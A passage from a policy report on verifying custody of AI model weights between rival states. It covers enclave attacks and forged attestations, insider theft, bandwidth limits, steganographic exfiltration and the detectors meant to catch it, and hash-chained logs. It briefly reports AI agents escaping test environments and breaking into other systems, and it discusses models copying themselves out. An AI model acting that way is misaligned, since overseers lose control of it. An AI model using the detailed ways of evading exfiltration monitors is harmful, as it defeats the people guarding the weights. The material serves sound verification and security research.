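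| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC processors | Control of the host machine, without physical access | Access to protected memory, and false attestations |
| AMD firmware report, August 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on several EPYC generations | Physical access | Its own code on the processor's security chip |

TEE.fail is the most important of these for custody because it works against the processors that Nvidia's protected mode depends on. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker with the stolen keys can run AI work without any of the protections that the attestation certifies. An inspectorate could not easily switch to a safer brand. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* cites Ars Technica's observation that whole industries, including defense contractors, rely on enclaves from just three makers, Nvidia,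 AMD and Intel.

In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel names its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and repeats that such attacks, which require access to the motherboard, are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no fix. It gave the same answer to researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham about another attack of this kind in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

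The companies have been open about this limit, since their documents excluded physical attacks before anyone demonstrated one. But relying on their attestations in a treaty would mean using the product for a purpose its makers disclaim.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) places the August finding outside the threat model too, but the company released fixes anyway, most of them months before it published the notice. An inspectorate could refuse to release keys to machines without the fixes. It could not do the same for TEE.fail, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain on enclaves. That weakness is in the hardware and will last as long as the processors do.

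Fabricked poses a different problem because it worked every time and required no physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. Cameras pointed at the servers would record nothing unusual, so the inspectorate would depend on the maker to find and fix such flaws before State A used them.

### What a stolen key would do to the log

Site 2 has 512 chips in 64 servers of eight, and two servers are just enough to hold M. If State A had taken the signing keys from two servers, it could run version 2 on them with filter F3 off while their signed log entries still showed the filter on. At the chips' rated speed, the two servers could produce up to about 150,000 tokens a second, far more than an intelligence service would need for most purposes.

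The inspectorate's software would accept the entries because their signatures would be valid. TEE.fail produced an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust rating. The inspectors' other instruments would not help much either, because the cameras would show the same racks and the electricity meter would show nearly the same load. A filter adds little to the work of running M.

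As OPAQUE's Siddique warned, a key broker would accept the forgery too, and could release M's key to a machine with no enclave. The WireTap researchers similarly joined a blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret that protects the network's data. If State B had lent M to State A, releasing the key would give State A the readable weights. The log would then cover only the copies that State A chose to keep at Site 2.

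Inspectors who discovered the theft would still have to doubt the log entries made since the server was last examined. If they found on 2 September that the key of a server at Site 2 had been stolen, and nobody had examined the server since M went into service on 20 March, they would have to doubt 166 days of entries. Monthly examinations would reduce that to about 30 days.

Once everyone knows that keys can leak, State A could also dismiss a genuine log entry that shows it breaking the rules by claiming that somebody else forged it. The claim would be hard to refute if a rival's factory made the chip, because the factory might have kept a copy of the key.

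### Distrust of the chip's maker

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, each Nvidia GPU has an identity key fused into it and starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. Cloud customers want this because it keeps out tampered software, but a foreign government may notice that an American company can change what its chips do, and that the US government can give that company orders. An engineer at Ritual notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and forbid recipients to mention the demand. The engineer suggests that the government could use one to get the signing keys of individual Intel or AMD processors, but calls this speculative.

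China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged hidden functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It published no evidence that the H20 had such functions, and Nvidia denied that it did.

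The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. As drafted, it would let companies verify a chip's location through inspections of the facility, statements by the company, or signals from the chip itself. The signal method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of it. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

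Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill's backers on the House committee on China present it as a requirement for location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* ("Chip Security Act passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee", 2026) reports that the version the Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

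The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

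Even if Foster is right, he is writing about smugglers, who have fewer resources than a government. MIRI writes that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and faking its location.

An exporter that unilaterally adds location checks to its chips makes a later treaty harder, because the treaty would require Beijing to accept chips with a similar function. The treaty's chips could be safer, because both sides would have read and approved the design. But Chinese officials would still have to check that the actual chips matched that design and did nothing else.

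When State A makes its own chips, State B is the one with reason to distrust them. If State A's factory puts the signing keys into the chips, it can keep a copy of every key, and State A can then forge attestations without attacking the hardware. An attestation from such a chip amounts to one part of State A's government vouching for another. China has good reasons to replace American chips with its own, and the more it does so, the more a custody regime would depend on chips of this kind.

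### Remedies and how ready they are

Petrie and colleagues propose a tamper-responding enclosure to defend against physical attack. Scher and Thiergart rate enclosures that only show tampering as highly feasible within one to five years, and enclosures that disable the chip as having medium feasibility over the same period. For a log, evidence of tampering may be enough, because inspectors who find a broken seal can discard the server's recent entries and demand an explanation. The weights need an enclosure that wipes the keys before an attacker can extract them, because by the time inspectors find a broken seal, the weights may already have been taken.

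Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in small sealed modules that erase their contents when opened. An enclosure for AI servers is harder to build because a server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, and its power, cooling and fast network links all have to pass through the wall that is supposed to detect intruders.

Until such enclosures exist, inspectors could combine today's enclaves with seals and cameras, which would at least expose attacks that require physical access to the machine. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart think that operating licenses built into chip firmware would almost certainly fail against a state on their own, but might be effective with cameras watching the chips. The cameras would have to start watching the servers before installation, since State A could otherwise deliver machines it had already altered.

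**Jointly designed chips.** An enclosure doesn't help if the chip inside it has a hidden function. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each rival make part of the guarantee hardware, and this division of work could extend to the log. Each entry would need two signatures, one from a State A chip and one from a State B chip, so State B could rely on its own chip's signature alone. To keep the State B chip from spying, State A could route all of that chip's output through the State A chip. Each chip could generate its signing key internally, so that no factory ever had a copy.

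The State B chip would still sit in State A's building, so this arrangement would also need the sealed enclosure. The arrangement is far from ready. The closest available estimate is Scher and Thiergart's two to five years for the full flexHEG design, which assumes political support that neither the United States nor China has shown. They expect the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure to be the main difficulties.

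**Random destructive inspection.** Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors compare a few randomly chosen chips from a factory with the approved design. A small team of experts from each country would do the comparison and would have to keep the design secret. The most thorough comparison would destroy the chip, because the team would take it apart layer by layer.

Taking a large enough sample of chips is easy. If somebody had altered 1 percent of a large batch, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. At about $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost $9 million, which is little compared with the price of a large data center. Recognizing the alteration is harder because an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a hidden function might need only a tiny share of them.

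Sampling is much less effective against the host. If State A had tampered with two of Site 2's 64 servers, inspectors who took apart five at random would have a 15 percent chance of choosing at least one of the two. If they took apart 20, nearly a third of the site, the chance would be only 53 percent. Destructive inspection is therefore a reasonable check on chipmakers, whose cheating would usually affect many chips, but a poor check on a host, who needs to tamper with only a few.

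Instead of relying on signatures from State A's machines, the inspectorate could also repeat a sample of State A's declared computations in a data center that both states trust. For job 417, it would need version 1 of M, the training data and the settings of the run. If the repeated run did not produce version 2, the log entry would be false, whatever key had signed it. State A would agree only if it was sure that M and the data would not leak from the data center, and State B would have to be sure that State A had not rigged the machines there.

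A single building is much easier to secure than every data center in the world. Repeating 1 percent of the work of 50,000 chips takes about 500 chips, few enough for both sides to choose them together and guard them around the clock. Since neither side would be alone with the machines, physical attacks like TEE.fail would matter less. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the center could also limit how much data leaves and employ staff who live on site with little outside contact. Adopting these measures would depend more on political will than on new chips.

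The engineer at Ritual points out that having more operators makes it easier to catch a false result but harder to keep a secret. Here, the two sides could run each job on both State A's and State B's chips, and investigate any results that differed by more than the small rounding differences between chips. This would make a rigged chip easy to catch. But each set of chips would be another place from which M could leak, so State A's secrets would depend on the walls, the guards and the restricted link.

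Scher and Thiergart estimate that a mutually trusted data center would take one to six years and warn that it might need new AI chips. In a study published later, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford propose a similar center alongside simple verification devices in the data centers that it checks. They judge that rules on data center computations are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons even then.

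Their estimate deserves some weight because they assume difficult conditions, including armed forces that use AI for secret purposes and treaties that regulate even those uses. But it does not independently support Scher and Thiergart, because Scher is a co-author.

### A test with real attackers

Governments could test a sealed enclave by trying to break it. Suppose State A and State B each received 20 units of the exact design they would install in their data centers, along with all the design documents. Each unit would contain a signing key and a worthless model with a secret sentence stored in its weights. Each state's best laboratory would have a year and an unlimited budget to recover the sentence or produce a false log entry that the inspectorate's software accepted.

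The enclaves now on sale would fail this test quickly, since university researchers have already extracted their keys on a small budget. The harder problem is getting an honest report on a better design. State B wants to know whether State A could break the units, but any method a laboratory found would also let State B cheat. The laboratory might call the design sound and keep the method for later. The two governments could reduce this risk by inviting university teams and paying large prizes for published results. They could also plant a few units with known flaws among the 20 and see whether the laboratories reported the flaws.

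One successful attack would be enough to reject a design. A year without one would show only that breaking it cost more than the laboratories had spent, and each government would have to compare that cost with M's value to its rival. Scher and Thiergart also warn that verification mechanisms that hold up against highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. The laboratories should therefore be free to attack with their best models, and they would need to repeat the test when better ones arrive.

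## Can copies outside custody be ruled out?

A server design that survived such a test would give inspectors a log they could trust, but only for work done on those servers. If an engineer copied M to a drive in February, before logging began, the log would not include that copy. The inspectorate also has to rule out copies that were never on the monitored servers before it can conclude that State A keeps M only where it says it does.

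Somebody may have copied the weights before the log began, an insider may have stolen a copy, or State A may have ordered one made. State A may also have trained another model without declaring it, and some companies have already published their models' weights online.

### Copies older than the log

By 3 March, when State A declared M, its engineers had been handling the weights for months. During a long training run, engineers save the weights regularly in case something fails, and the finished model goes to testing teams, backup systems and perhaps other data centers. An inspector can count the two copies in Vault 2 but has only State A's word that it wiped the rest.

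The usual remedy would be a baseline inspection, in which inspectors go through storage records and backups, list every machine that has ever held M, and ask the engineers where else they sent it. This should find most copies that State A had forgotten, but it would rarely find one that State A wanted to keep, because its staff can edit the records and hide a portable drive almost anywhere.

Inspectors can more reliably rule out outside copies of a model that hasn't been trained yet, because logging can start before training does. If the model is trained on the locked chips that Petrie and colleagues propose, or inspectors watch the building throughout the run, there should be no unrecorded earlier copy. A realistic agreement might therefore apply full custody only to new models and accept that outside copies of old ones can't be ruled out. That gap would matter less as better models appeared,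 although an old model that can help someone build a weapon would still have that ability.

### Insiders and RAND's five levels

AI companies already try to block theft by insiders, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, supplied a common scale for how well they do it. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for the report, and defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 most of those powers' top-priority operations.

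The upper levels are expensive. SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security. SL5 calls for eight layers, supervised access for everyone, and a storage network with no outside connection. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely. Some thought SL3 was enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They also disagreed on whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

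By its own account, the AI company Anthropic is nearer the middle of the scale. In May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states. The policy behind them expressly left insiders working for a state out of its scope. The 2026 version of the policy is more cautious about promising SL4. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that SL4 is now a recommendation to the whole industry, because Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. It adds that Anthropic is not weakening any existing protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still opens with Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft of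 its models as a goal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public commitments on security. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that does not rule out thefts that nobody noticed. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

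The SL5 Task Force hopes to make the top security level available to companies by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues thank security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic among their contributors, though this doesn't commit either company to the standard. Their main safeguards against insiders are two-person approval and five tiers of vetting, and they acknowledge that a private company's vetting may not be good enough. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets.

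Two-person approval works well against a lone thief but fails if two people cooperate. Custody would also add insiders, because inspectors would have access to the vault and State A could not vet them as it vets its own staff. AI models might be insiders too. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out as a separate insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to it yet. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems.

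### How fast a terabyte can leave

Limits on outgoing data, which rely on the sheer size of the weights, are meant to work even when vetting has failed. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a link of one gigabit (10^9 bits) a second takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

to carry it, or about 2.2 hours. At a megabit a second, it takes a thousand times as long. For a service that sends out text, the useful measure is tokens, at about 2 bytes each.

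| What the outgoing link can carry | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 10,000 tokens a second | 19 months |
| 1 million tokens a second | 6 days |
| 5 million tokens a second, the most that Site 2 could produce | 28 hours |

A company that uses M only for its own research could work within a limit of 10,000 tokens a second, and a thief would need more than a year and a half of uninterrupted access to extract the weights. But the limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, and a service with millions of users needs enough bandwidth for a thief to extract the weights within days. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so heatedly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use, and both groups could be right about different services.

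Operators can narrow the link by doing more of the work inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out summaries instead of full results. If nine-tenths of M's tokens were reasoning that users didn't need to see, the link could have a tenth of the capacity. In 2025, Anthropic called its own bandwidth limits preliminary and said it expected them eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

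The times in the table are upper limits, because a thief can compress the file. A compressed model normally has to run efficiently, but a thief only needs to rebuild the original later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) drops that requirement and reports compression of well over 16 times with little loss. Compressing M 16 times would cut the 93 days to less than six, though M might shrink by less because the example already assumes weights rounded to one byte each. A smaller model, with 120 billion one-byte weights, would take eleven days to send out at a megabit a second even without compression.

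### Checking that the answers are answers

For a busy service, the inspectorate would have to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. Raw weights sent to a customer would look like gibberish, and a simple filter would stop them. Steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, is harder to catch. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word, and a tampered server could encode the weights in its choices.

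*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check based on how models choose words. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed should therefore get the same answer. A gateway records the request, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server repeats a random sample of the requests and compares the answers token by token. If the original server had changed its words to carry a message, some tokens would not match.

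Even untampered answers vary slightly, because chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. An attacker can hide data only within this variation. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data could carry smuggled weights. At that rate, smuggling a one-terabyte model out through a service that sends a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one, and the six days for a service that sends a million tokens a second would become more than three years.

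*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026), a follow-up with one author in common, found that turning this check into a usable alarm is difficult. It tested the 2025 method, which rates each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. The 2025 study did not specify how to combine the ratings over time, so the follow-up used its own rule of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, the alarm went off for nearly every honest stream of answers. It missed the simpler of two attacks completely, because the altered tokens were all plausible choices and rated no worse than suspicious. The follow-up's own method measures how often whole answers deviate in trusted operation, then accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. It caught the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and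 never raised a false alarm in the tests.

An attacker who also knew the seed did better, because he could limit his changes to places where honest servers often disagree. On one model he leaked 0.03 bits per token, and the new alarm did not go off on any of the test's 250 answers. A longer test might have caught him. Even undetected, he could leak only about 30,000 bits a second from a million tokens a second, so a terabyte would take more than eight years. If the file were compressed 16 times, it would take about six months.

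Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks can still carry small secrets. For custody, the most important of these is the 32-byte key to M. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking it would take about 8,500 tokens, which a busy service sends in a hundredth of a second. The thief would still need the encrypted file, but could take it from a drive that nobody wiped. Operators should therefore wipe the key from a server as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

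Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the server that runs the model but not the gateway, the log or the server that checks the answers. They also exclude physical theft. If the host is the attacker, it may control all of these systems, so inspectors would have to run the gateway and the checking server themselves. The checking server needs the weights and the text of users' requests, which State A would be very unlikely to give to foreigners.

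Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a leak lasting months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. This is more reassuring to a company that sells access to its latest model than to an inspectorate trying to contain a dangerous ability.

### When the state orders the copy

Most of these safeguards fail if State A's government orders the copy, because the custodians and the security staff work for it.

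The control for this case is the joint security that Scher and Thiergart describe. Here, inspectors would search what leaves and hold the device that limits outgoing data. This could work reasonably well for stored weights, because nobody needs to open the vault and State A would have to break a seal to reach them. Once M is in use, today's enclaves would not protect its weights from a host that can take the servers apart.

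State A would still need somewhere to run the copy, which gives inspectors another chance to detect it. They could notice thousands of undeclared chips, but probably not the two servers an intelligence service could use to run an unfiltered M for its analysts.

State B could also search for copies itself, using satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show how much computing and electrical capacity a state is building, but are of limited use for learning what its computers do. They would be even less useful for finding a copy on a drive in a safe. Of all the gaps, the inability to rule out hidden copies seems the furthest from a solution, and it matters most to a rival.

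### Models that nobody declares

State A could also declare M and keep quiet about a better model. Scher and Thiergart would look for the chips that such a model requires rather than for secret data centers. Hidden data centers are hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to look for. But advanced chips come from a few factories, which inspectors could watch. Owners would then report how their chips were used and show that too little time was left over for a forbidden run.

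This accounting has to be very accurate. Suppose that an agreement covers every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A thousand H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each, would take

10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or nearly four months, and perhaps twice that in practice. They would draw about 1.2 megawatts, no more than many factories use. If the world had three million such chips, the missing thousand would be one in every 3,000. Inspectors who could account for 99 percent of all chips, which would be a remarkable achievement, might still miss 30 such clusters.

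The control works better for the largest training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same four months would take 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide from a system that tracked chips from the factory. How well the inspectorate can enforce an agreement therefore depends on the agreement's compute threshold, and a low threshold covers models that a state could train in secret.

Some of what makes a model good is not in its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the methods behind AI progress are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that people can pass some of them on in one brief conversation. A researcher who left State A's project could help another country train a model like M without taking any files. Custody does not prevent imitation either, since anyone who can send M enough questions can train another model on its answers.

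### Weights already published

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, and on July 27 it put the full weights online for anyone to download. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. On the website Hugging Face alone, developers have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

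No control catches copies of a published model. RAND concluded in 2024 that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. An agreement can only prevent such copies before publication, and China may be moving toward controls at that stage. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing under which basic models would need only a filing, advanced ones would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. The Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, but there is no law yet. Review before publication wouldn't help with Kimi K3, which is already public. It could work well for Kimi K3's successor, because a company can't easily publish a model in secret.

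An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for now, since most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a dangerous scale. Most people do lack it, but sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars, which a government or a wealthy criminal group can afford. Zhipu also publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer.

Published models limit what custody can achieve, because locking up M protects others only from what M can do and the best published model can't. They also make a copy of M easier to hide. Suppose an inspector finds an unlogged terabyte of weights in a State A laboratory, and the staff say it is a modified Kimi K3. The hash will match nothing, so the inspector will have to compare the weights themselves with the published ones. Lightly fine-tuned weights should still be very similar to the originals, but heavier changes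 would make the comparison harder, and State A might object that its modifications are secret.

### What people know

The interviews and whistleblower programs that Scher and Thiergart propose can expose a copy that left no trace in logs or on networks. How well they work depends on how many people know about the copy.

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden copy of M has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others.

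| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |

The 2 percent is invented, and people in a closely watched program do not decide independently whether to report, since one arrest may silence the rest. But the chance of a report should still rise with the number of people who know. A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and somebody will probably talk sooner or later. Making and storing a copy may need only two or three people, so witnesses are a much weaker control against it. A state that wanted to use its copy would have to tell more people, which would raise the risk of a report.

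Good security makes insider reporting a weaker check on hidden copies. RAND's stricter experts want at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, and the SL5 draft would place its custodians under intensive monitoring and restrict them even after they leave. These measures protect against theft, but they also leave fewer potential witnesses, all of whom the state watches closely. Secrecy laws can also discourage reporting. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese officials have raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Under such a rule, an engineer who told inspectors about a hidden copy might be committing an offense. A custody agreement would therefore need to exempt reports to the inspectorate, and State A would have to honor the exemption even when a report embarrassed it.

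### Proving a negative

A state accused of hiding a copy cannot prove that it has none. Finding one hidden drive would show that the state was cheating, but searching a hundred safes without finding one would show only that those safes held no copy. Harack and colleagues list this unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

Inspections can still change how likely cheating seems. Suppose State B starts with a 30 percent suspicion that State A has a hidden copy of M, and that interviews would have a 10 percent chance of exposing it each year. After five years in which they found nothing, State B's suspicion should fall to about 20 percent:

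0.3 × 0.9^5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7) = 0.20

Harack and colleagues recommend combining methods because each has weaknesses. If State B added chip accounting and its own intelligence work, each with another 10 percent chance, the suspicion would fall to about 8 percent over the same five years. This assumes the methods fail independently. Chip accounting would miss a copy that State A keeps on a drive and never runs, and State B's suspicion should then fall more slowly.

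Whether 8 percent is low enough depends on what a hidden copy could do. If the agreement is meant to stop armies from using M on a large scale, State B can tolerate some risk of a hidden copy, because such use would need many chips and many people. If one copy of M could help a small group cause a catastrophe, 8 percent is far too high, and so is almost any figure that inspectors could reach for a model trained before they arrived.

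## Can a log prove compliance without revealing the use?

Even if State B accepted the remaining risk of a hidden copy, it would still want to know that State A follows the rules for the logged copies. The sample log for M leaves out prompts, outputs and training data, but State A may be reluctant to share even the remaining fields. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses game theory to study two states racing toward AGI, concludes that whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that transparency would harm more. It recommends that governments invest in ways to check compliance without exposing sensitive information.

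### What each field reveals

| Field | M's log | What State B can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Request at 08:30, approval at 10:10, run from 10:15 | How fast State A's officials act, and whether they work through a holiday |
| Chips | 128 | How much hardware State A can free at short notice |
| Size of run | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | How much training data State A used |
| Data source | Hash 52f0…3b | Whether State A has used the same data before |
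| Destination | Drive 88 goes to Site 2 | Which sites get new versions first |
| Pattern over months | All entries together | State A's development schedule and any break in its routine |

The size of a run is hard to disguise. Training M takes about 3 × 10^11 operations per token, so State B can divide the total number of operations by that and get a billion tokens, even if State A deletes the token count from the entry. The hash of the data can also reveal which data set State A used, because State B can hash every data set it has and look for a match.

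The entries reveal the most when read together. Suppose State A usually fine-tunes M once a month, then logs nine short runs in one week and sends each result to a site beside its naval headquarters. Even without reading any prompts, State B would suspect that the navy was preparing something. War on the Rocks adds that records of chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is.

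If State A reported monthly totals instead, any totals vague enough to hide its schedule would also hide violations. A site with 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a month, and 1 percent of that is enough for more than 400 runs the size of job 417.

A better approach is to keep detailed entries and let outsiders learn only whether particular claims about them are true. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives examples such as the claim that the chips are serving a specific model that has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November, also starts by turning goals into checkable claims. It describes three complementary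 approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For M's log, oversight could mean reviewers who report only a verdict, proof could mean cryptography, and infrastructure could mean devices that record what the chips do. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

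### Commitments and chained entries

State A could keep the full entries and send the inspectorate only a fingerprint of each. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly using cryptography, among the ways to verify what AI developers do. The basic method is to chain the entries by computing each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

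As a toy example, suppose State A logs three fine-tuning runs of 3, 5 and 2 units, where a unit is 10^20 FLOP. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the new entry, and keeping the remainder after division by 97. The starting fingerprint is 1.

| Run | Size, which State A keeps to itself | Calculation | Fingerprint sent to the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
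| 1 | 3 | 10 × 1 + 3 = 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 × 13 + 5 = 135 | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 × 38 + 2 = 382 | 91 |

If State A later claims the first run was only 1 unit, the fingerprints become 11, 18 and 85, and the last no longer matches the 91 the inspectorate has on file. With this toy rule, State A could bring the last fingerprint back to 91 by also changing the third entry from 2 to 8, though the first two fingerprints would still be wrong. With a real hash function, nobody can find such a change in practice.

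Even a real hash could reveal the size of a run, because size has few plausible values. If State A rounds sizes to one digit, there are only 54 possibilities between 10^18 and 10^24 FLOP, and State B could hash them all instantly and see which one matches. State A therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals that number only if inspectors ask to see the entry. Cryptographers call this a commitment, since State A can no longer change the entry but nobody else can guess it.

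State B could still learn something from when each fingerprint arrives. State A can prevent this by sending one every hour, with a blank entry if nothing happened. It should also send the same fingerprints to every party, because otherwise it could keep one chain for State B and a different one for State C.

These measures only prevent State A from changing its account later. If the entry for job 417 was false on 11 March, the chain preserves the false entry.

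### Repeating some of the work

To find false entries, inspectors can choose some at random, have State A open them, and repeat the work. The idea goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs without exposing developers' models or data. In his design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how the training produced those weights. Shavit would also have inspectors track chips through the supply chain, as Scher and Thiergart later proposed.

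Shavit was concerned with very large runs, but frequent snapshots would also detect smaller ones. Job 417 used 128 chips for 79 minutes, which is about seven days of work for a single chip. If each chip saved one snapshot a day at a random moment, the job would leave about seven snapshots. A snapshot that matched no log entry would be evidence of an unlogged run, as long as State A had not tampered with the software that takes the snapshots.

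Scher and Thiergart would repeat job 417 in their mutually trusted data center, which may take years to build. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, would instead put the computers in a sealed room inside State A's own data center, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It would work as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. State A keeps the data, and the inspectorate gets only the hashes.
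2. The inspectorate later picks some hashes at random, and State A has to produce the data behind them. If it can't, it has failed the check.
3. The data goes into the sealed room, which contains three small clusters of computers. State A trusts one, State B trusts another and a third country trusts the last.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and judges whether it complied with the rules.
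5. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves on a cable that both sides can read. If they disagree, nothing leaves, and the two sides investigate.

The fast chips in these clusters don't have to be trustworthy, because a much simpler device gives them the inputs of a computation but not the declared answer. A rigged chip therefore can't just repeat what State A claimed. The draft expresses hope that most of this can be built from existing components within months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware. No working version exists, and the draft invites readers to find its flaws.

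The sealed room would hold everything that State A wants to protect, in readable form. State B's cluster would process M's weights and the training data, and the secrecy of both would depend on how little gets out. According to the draft, State B's cluster could disagree on purpose, and each false disagreement would send out one bit. With 400 checks a year, the pattern of agreement and disagreement could carry 400 bits, more than the 256 bits of M's key. If the two states tolerated at most three disagreements a year, the pattern could carry only about 23 bits, not quite three letters of text, because there are about 10.7 million ways to place up to three disagreements among 400 checks.

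Small rounding differences will also cause honest disagreements, so State A has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests it processed together, or an honest entry could look false. A cheating state could also blame a mismatch on a fault. The draft therefore calls for the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from error or malice, but it leaves the design of that procedure to diplomats.

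### The odds of catching a false entry

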